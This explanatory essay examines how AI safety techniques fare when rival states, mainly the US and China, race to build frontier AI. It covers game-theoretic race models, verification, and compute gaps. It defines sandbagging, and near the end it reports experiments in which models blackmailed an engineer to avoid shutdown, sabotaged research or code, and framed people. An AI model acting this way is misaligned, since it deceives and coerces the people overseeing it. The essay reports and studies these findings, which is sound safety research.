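# How AI safety proposals change when rival states develop AI and distrust each other

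## The three settings safety proposals assume, and how to test a technique against them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' wishes. Researchers designed most of its techniques for one careful project, or for a few companies that answer to the same government. But the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, come mainly from companies in the United States and China, whose governments treat each other as rivals. Adversarial multipolar development is the general name for this situation, in which several states or state-backed developers build frontier AI at once, compete, and do not take each other's statements on trust. Some safety techniques still work almost unchanged under these conditions. Others slow a developer down, which gives a rival time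 to catch up, or depend on a promise that outsiders cannot check.

### The main techniques

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most of the practical work is training, in which people or other AI systems grade a model's behaviour and the training process pushes the model towards behaviour that gets good grades. Control means limiting what the system can reach and monitoring what it does, so that it cannot do serious harm even if alignment has failed. Google's safety plan of April 2025, which the essay *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* quotes, treats the two as successive lines of defence.

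An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon. A model that recognises a test may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an interpretability audit, researchers try to get around this by inspecting the model's internal computations for signs of dangerous goals or knowledge, but the science behind these audits is still young.

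Staged deployment means releasing a model to growing groups of users, with checks between stages, so that faults show up while few people depend on it. A conditional commitment is a promise to apply a safeguard or stop if a stated condition is met, such as a model reaching a capability threshold. The large AI companies have published safety frameworks built around such promises. Developers can also share safety research, so that a method found in one laboratory protects users of another's models. But sharing a safety method may reveal how its inventor builds models, or make a rival's models more useful.

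Nearly all of this takes time or money or reduces performance, which researchers call the safety tax. Other methods exist only because rivals distrust each other. One is verification, which means using evidence rather than trust to check that another party keeps a rule. The party being inspected is the prover, and the inspector is the verifier. States might also sign treaties to slow development, threaten to sabotage a rival's projects, or try to get far enough ahead that they have time to be careful.

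### A single project, a common authority, or rival states

The easiest setting for safety work has one project and no competitor close enough to matter. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supposes that the US government takes direct control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need more senior approval. The engineers would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use) before training began, after its main phase, before the project used the model internally, and before the model got any new permissions. A board would then have to approve the next step by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse expects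 that nobody will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models in time, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

A single project can set one list of pause thresholds without worrying, as competing companies must, that the least careful company will benefit from them. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a clause in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a US developer, that let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. But the project still has foreign rivals, and two of its seven safety features exist because of them: a division that tracks adversaries' progress and prepares for crises, and a programme to build verification technology for possible agreements. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that when tests prove inconclusive, which is when the safety rules are supposed to constrain the project, fear of being overtaken by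 a foreign rival may tempt it to accept some risk of catastrophe.

In another common setting, several developers compete but answer to one authority. The regulator can impose the same tests on all of them, so a company that tests thoroughly does not lose customers to one that skips testing. It can also demand documents and punish companies that falsify them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice roughly assumes this setting. It tells companies how to meet their legal duties on transparency, safety and security, and most of the major ones have agreed to follow it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London institute Chatham House, describes how weak the authority is in practice. The code is contested and not binding, and regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves. The EU's AI Act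 set aside €1 billion for enforcement and implementation, while an industry estimate puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. But these weaknesses come from a lack of money and will, and a government could correct them by law.

Rival states have no such government over them. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States and China resist an enforceable agreement for different reasons. The United States sees no point in binding its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home if it wanted to. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Wilkinson and colleagues think durable rules may come only after a crisis. They wrote in March 2026, before the two governments held talks on AI later that year, but talks between leaders do not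 by themselves remove either obstacle. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that defence spending and the wish for technological independence may also bring other countries into the race.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) covers more of this subject than most papers do. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They describe four scenarios. In a US National Project, the government races to build superintelligence, then uses it to establish control over AI development worldwide. Light-Touch continues the present arrangement, in which private companies lead and the government intervenes little. Under Threat of Sabotage, states keep each other's AI below a dangerous level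 by threatening to sabotage any project that exceeds it. In Off Switch and Halt, the scenario they favour, the world first builds the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later uses them. They rate the danger in each scenario as follows:

| Scenario | Closest setting | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | Single project, with rivals abroad | High | Low | High | High |
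| Light-Touch | Several developers under a weak authority | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Rival states that build a common authority | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

"Lock-in" here means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, based on general descriptions of the scenarios, so they should not carry much weight as measurements. A reader who thinks alignment is easier than Barnett and Scher do would lower the first "High" in the table, but not the rating for war, because a race for superiority provokes rivals whether or not the resulting AI is aligned. Their preferred scenario, a halt, looks good partly because it assumes that rivals have already accepted monitoring and enforcement, which is the hardest step.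 They list it as difficult to implement and do not consider it a complete strategy, since somebody must still decide how development resumes.

The choice of setting is easy to overlook because a plan usually states it, if at all, as one condition among many. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in a shortened version of Google's plan, all of which must hold. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. "No rival forces us to hurry" is a condition of this sort, and the developer cannot make it true by working harder on the model.

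### Greenblatt's plans A to E

The three settings differ in who has authority over whom. They don't specify how much time a developer has, though much safety work depends on it. Lead time is how long a developer could pause before its nearest rival caught up. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), sorts responses to misalignment by lead time and by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up for safety. Its scale runs from the most favourable case to the least.

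| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly indifferent | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | None |

Plan A allows a slow, supervised rise in AI capability with heavy spending on safety throughout. (The AI 2040 proposal, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan for a verified US-China slowdown, is also titled "Plan A" but is a separate document.) Plan C aims only for a quick handoff, in which people pass the remaining safety work to AI systems that seem trustworthy enough, even if the methods for making them so are crude. Under Plan D, a few employees get a limited share of the company's computing power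 and try to get as much useful safety research from the models as they can. Under Plan E, there is so little dedicated effort that the main task is to create some political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk that AI systems take over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These numbers are one author's judgement, and other informed people would choose very different ones. They also don't isolate the effect of lead time, because the will to use that time declines along with it from Plan A to Plan E. Plan A assumes both ten years of lead time and the will to use them. A company that is nine months ahead but spends all nine on a more capable model has no lead time for safety work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 post that works through a Plan C scenario, explicitly assumes that the leading company is willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

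Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, where no treaty exists and the people inside AI companies matter most. A technique that works only under Plan A would therefore be of little use in those cases.

### Four questions for every technique

Whether a technique still works among distrustful rivals depends on the answers to four questions.

- Does it help a state that uses it alone?
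- Does it use up lead time?
- Does it require believing a rival?
- Does it require showing a rival one's secrets?

A technique can pass the test of helping a state that acts alone and still leave most of the danger in place. A monitor that catches a misbehaving model in a Californian data centre makes that data centre safer whatever happens elsewhere. But it does nothing about a dangerous model in China, and if such a model escaped human control, the damage would spread beyond China.

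Three months of extra testing shorten a developer's lead by three months only if the next model has to wait for the results. If the tests run alongside other work, they still add to the developer's staff and chip costs, but they shorten the lead much less.

The problems of belief and secrecy are linked because proving compliance means revealing information. Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Each needs evidence that the other is complying, and the obvious evidence is the other's training records, chip inventories and perhaps the model itself, which are the things a state most wants to hide. Much of the technical work on verification aims to let the verifier learn whether a rule holds and little else.

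The simplest tool for this is the hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of data that lets a verifier check a later disclosure against the original. A hash function turns a file of any length, from one sentence to a model's complete weights, into a string of fixed length (256 bits in one widely used standard). Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string. A sound hash function also makes it infeasible to find two files with the same string, or to work backwards from the string to the file. To commit to a training log *x*, the prover picks a long random number *r*, computes *c* = *H*(*r*, *x*), where *H* is the hash function, and gives *c* to the verifier while keeping the log secret. If the two sides later agree on an inspection, the prover hands over *x* and *r*, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the result matches *c*, nobody has altered the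 log since the commitment. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected that the file held one of a thousand possible values could hash all thousand and see which one matched. The method cannot establish that the log was true when the prover wrote it, because a false log would pass the same check.

The strict checkpoints in Hastings-Woodhouse's project show how the answers combine. A state benefits from adopting them even if no other state does, and it can do so without trusting anyone else's promises or revealing anything. But each halt reduces the state's lead over its rivals, so whether a government could keep to the checkpoints depends on the size of its lead.

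### The developers in late 2026

US companies have the strongest public models. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models of different years on one scale. Its weights stay on the company's servers, and customers can only send it requests. Several of China's best models have open weights, which anyone can download, run, test or modify. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which would also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model or stop users from training away its safeguards. Releasing weights can also reduce the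 marginal risk of other models, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, because a new model adds little danger if a free one can already do the same damage.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

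The 93-day figure measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas the American lead time depends on how long the follower will need to close the remaining gap. The figure was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because a month passed. It also leaves out whatever either side has not released, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company's own lead may be shorter than its country's if its nearest rival is another American company. Still, three months is near the bottom of the range Greenblatt assigns to Plan C, and far short of the one to three years of Plan B.

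Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Mozilla reports an average gap of about four months between open and closed models on an index that merges many benchmarks, and 4.4 months on the length of task that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a gap of six to seven months in cyberattack skills, although the leading open model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, which came out in August. In July the British and American government testing institutes published a joint study of an earlier Moonshot model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests gives a model a software vulnerability and asks for a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack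 ability, study shows*. That result is from the summer, before K3.1 Pro. Together, the figures suggest that a state can be close behind its rival in general ability but further behind in the particular skill that worries the rival.

The gap is much wider in compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Without access to the site, they counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, then worked out how much heat the units could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They inferred which chips probably filled the buildings from Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, assuming four months from sale to use. They estimated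 that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison.

That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites also doesn't show the gap between two countries, and Cottier and Bye think that a couple of other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it. But Huawei is also far behind Nvidia in total chip output. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by their performance and put Huawei's total at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, with US export controls limiting its means of catching up. Epoch AI's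 *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028, still only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

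## Why rivalry changes how much safety a state will pay for

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to do safety work or to build a stronger AI system, and its choice depends partly on what it expects those rivals to do. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of this choice. The models are too crude to forecast what Washington or Beijing will do, but they show fairly precisely which beliefs would lead a state to cut corners on safety.

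### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so adding a unit of safety sets a team back as much as losing a unit of capability. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

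A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* sets how much ability matters in the race. When *µ* is large, the outcome depends mostly on ability, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

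Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ* on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach it by cutting safety a little at a time in response to each other, much as companies do when they loosen their safety policies because a rival has.

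Armstrong and colleagues also solve their race model for teams that know only their own capability, *x*, and for teams that know everyone's. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up.

| What each team knows | Safety of the winner (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or 0 if *µ* ≥ *en* |
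| Its own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *µn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *µ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] |

If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5 know nothing, each chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the race ends in disaster 25% of the time. The next table gives the other probabilities for *µ* = 1.5.

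| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

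Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. Whether it is worse to know everyone's capability or only one's own depends on enmity, as the bottom row of the table shows. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that it is usually safer for states to know everyone's capability than only their own. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

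### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Advocates of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes this using the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and chiefly concerned with survival. Under those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the project. A system able to defeat the great powers' armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its developers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions.

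Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would prefer that both states hold back than that it race alone, and would race only because it expected its rival to. They call this a trust dilemma. The following payoffs illustrate it.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman's illustration uses 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone, which lowers the threshold to one-ninth. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That inference relies on joint restraint being worth far more than any other outcome, and nobody has measured how much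 more it is worth.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 4*p* for every possible *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and verification alone cannot solve it, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race. Someone must also penalise cheating. A penalty that lowered a lone racer's payoff by 2 on average, given the odds of detection, would bring the payoff back to 3 and restore the two-thirds threshold.

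So the dispute is mostly about whether racing alone beats joint restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, give an exact condition. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that develops at a normal pace against an accelerating rival comes first with probability *x*, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

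(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 1.6. If the shared cost is above 1.6, both countries can settle on the normal pace, but they can still settle on acceleration, because once the rival accelerates, a country bears *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the players race however large the catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second eliminates the value of waiting.

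*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the opposing case using the probability of doom, in which the winner loses control of its AI. If winning is a gain of *W* and doom is a loss of *D*, joint restraint is better than racing alone once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that mutual restraint could not hold unless the probability was "well north of 50%". That would be right if doom were only about as bad as winning is good.

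This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race to a rival with a well-behaved AI, so fear of losing cannot by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise the amount of trust a state needs before holding back. Suppose a state values winning at 1 and doom at −9, the probability of doom is 20%, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If the state values losing at −1, it should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If it values losing at −5, the figure is 71%. Exactly at the 10% threshold, it would need to be certain that its rival will hold back, so a 10% risk is enough for an agreement only if neither side doubts the other.

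*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in capability between the two states. In its model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. When the states are nearly level and rate the harm from a catastrophe below the danger of being overtaken, both race. If they rate the harm higher, they face a trust dilemma, and if they rate it very high, each pauses whatever the other does. The gap also makes a fourth outcome possible, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving towards restraint, but much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, which may be a poor guide to how governments judge the risk. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

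### Watching a rival and responding

In most of these models each side chooses once, but in reality a state can watch its rival and change course, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Abraham and colleagues also model countries choosing again in every round until someone builds AGI. Cooperation holds more easily if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, future rewards and the threat of future retaliation count for less. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also finds that cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

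The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the finishing line altogether. Two firms choose from moment to moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. The result depends on a single number for the danger of racing, the effective hazard:

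- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and a permanent race is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If *g*, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger because firms that stay within the safe limit can still grow almost as fast as those that race. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

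Secrecy weakens this kind of restraint. If firms see each other's internal progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, but when the danger is high enough, it lasts regardless of the delay.

Doubts about a rival's judgement also matter. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop permanently but suspect that a rival may never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. At moderate trust, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If detection becomes faster still,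 the firms may again stop at once.

The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues, for whom knowledge was dangerous, comes from differences in what rivals learn and whether they can respond. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how capable a rival is and then make a single choice, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what a rival is doing and can respond to it. A state deciding what to reveal should therefore distinguish between evidence that it has slowed down and evidence of how good its models are, though in practice the same inspection may reveal both.

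### How safer technology can lead to riskier use

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how cheaper and better safety methods can fail to fix rivals' underinvestment in safety. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any point a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

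In one of their numerical examples, *e* is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster per attempt, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both use the weaker version if the trailing state catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. So research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer but raise the overall probability that the race ends in disaster. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

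Risk compensation cancels the gain from a safety improvement when fear of an accident restrains the rivals and the improvement is just large enough to remove that fear. Stafford and colleagues mention fully autonomous weapons, which they say major powers have refrained from fielding partly for fear of horrific mistakes. If states already deploy their most powerful systems at every stage, they have no caution left to lose, and each further improvement reduces the danger. An improvement large enough to make even reckless use fairly safe also reduces the danger. More hostile rivals are more likely to be deploying recklessly already, so safety research is more clearly beneficial between bitter enemies than between mild competitors. Lower hostility still either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged.

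Stafford and colleagues also argue that closing the gap between rivals can make a race safer, contrary to the common view that close races are the most dangerous. A laggard that hates to lose may deploy inferior technology before understanding it if that technology still has a fair chance of winning. If the laggard caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, by contrast, a smaller lead always means less safety, unless the leader is already completely safe. Whether a Chinese developer three months behind is more dangerous than one that has drawn level therefore depends on whether the weaker AI could still win, which neither model can determine.

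### Where the assumptions matter

Most of these models have one winner. If several states could live with roughly equal AI systems, falling behind would do a state less harm, and it would have less reason to cut corners on safety. Some incentive would remain, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race even without a final prize. Dropping the one-winner assumption can also strengthen the case for restraint. The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If a loser's AI could cause it too, a second project would add a second chance of disaster, and the post's author says in a comment that pausing might then become the best choice whatever the rival did.

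The models also treat each state as one rational decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies and that both governments share the same view of the risks. If the governments disagree about the risks, one sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose one side values racing alone at 5 and the other values it at 3, with the rest of the payoffs as in the example above. The first will race, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Leaders may also have personal interests that differ from their country's. A reader of the LessWrong post points out that getting superintelligence quickly might allow an individual to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

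Belief in a race can also help to cause one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as letting the wish to reach AGI first drive one's AI policy, which means refusing to slow down and trying to slow others. One of the four assumptions behind this policy is that someone else is racing or is likely to. In a trust dilemma, whether a government races depends on this assumption, and a government that acts on it gives its rival good reason to assume the same.

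Whether a disaster would harm everyone matters less. Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the damage falls mainly on the state that caused it, and their main results held. In that version, a state no longer has a reason to deploy early to prevent a rival's accident, but it still wants to win.

A more hopeful reply to all these models is that a state has its own reason to avoid losing control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the more powerful a state expects superintelligence to be, the more reason it has to fear its own. The reply is correct, but the race models already include this incentive. In the first example, the two hostile teams chose a safety level of 0.75 without any treaty or regulator, because a disaster would have hurt them too.

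But self-interest does not lead a state to full safety, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build, accepting a 10% danger to avoid a 20% one. If an agreement brought the chance that China would build it below 10%, the same government would hold back.

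The least realistic assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model may be that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, and that developers know this. Developers often can't tell in advance how much a precaution will slow them down, and some precautions barely slow them down at all. Training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, so even a reckless developer has reason to do some of it.

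## Alignment training and control inside one developer's own systems

A developer can train its models to behave well, and can limit and monitor what they do on its own computers, without anyone else's consent. Rivalry therefore interferes with these measures less than with any others, though they still carry a safety tax. In 2026, an American and a Chinese developer each published experiments that give some idea of how much such measures improve safety.

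### Training for good behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and looked for remedies that would also work in unfamiliar situations.

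Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training. Almost all of it consisted of chats, whereas the blackmail test uses the model as an agent, a system that acts through software tools. They think that the model, lacking relevant training, fell back on expectations from the text it first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about untrustworthy machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

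To compare remedies, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 further on different sets of data. They then tested it in three kinds of scenario designed to tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so. AI developers measure text in tokens, which are words or word fragments.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
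| None | 0 | 22% |
| Traps like those in the test, which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar traps, with the AI giving ethical reasons for declining | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of good conduct had surprisingly little effect until they included reasons. In the smallest dataset, which contains no traps, a user describes a dilemma and the AI gives advice. This dataset worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, so the model had probably learned something broader than how to handle traps. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude wrote each one and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, hardly better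 than with no added training.

Another method, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

All this gives a developer a model that misbehaves less often in the situations the developer has tested. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out other situations in which Claude would take harmful action, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In later case studies on Anthropic's research blog, models from several developers still sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

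Training on 3 million tokens takes very little compute compared with a frontier model's initial training, which uses trillions. Most of the effort went into finding the right tokens, which took many rounds of experiments by skilled researchers who might otherwise have been making the next model more capable.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Moonshot deliberately gave up some of its model's capability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability had grown as the company scaled up its later training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

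Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had three attempts to turn each recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's figures of 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

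The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Maier calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests, and the model still completes 81% of the tasks, which is a lot of hacking ability for a model that anyone can download.

The removal seems to have done little harm to general coding ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Measuring the exact loss would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test.

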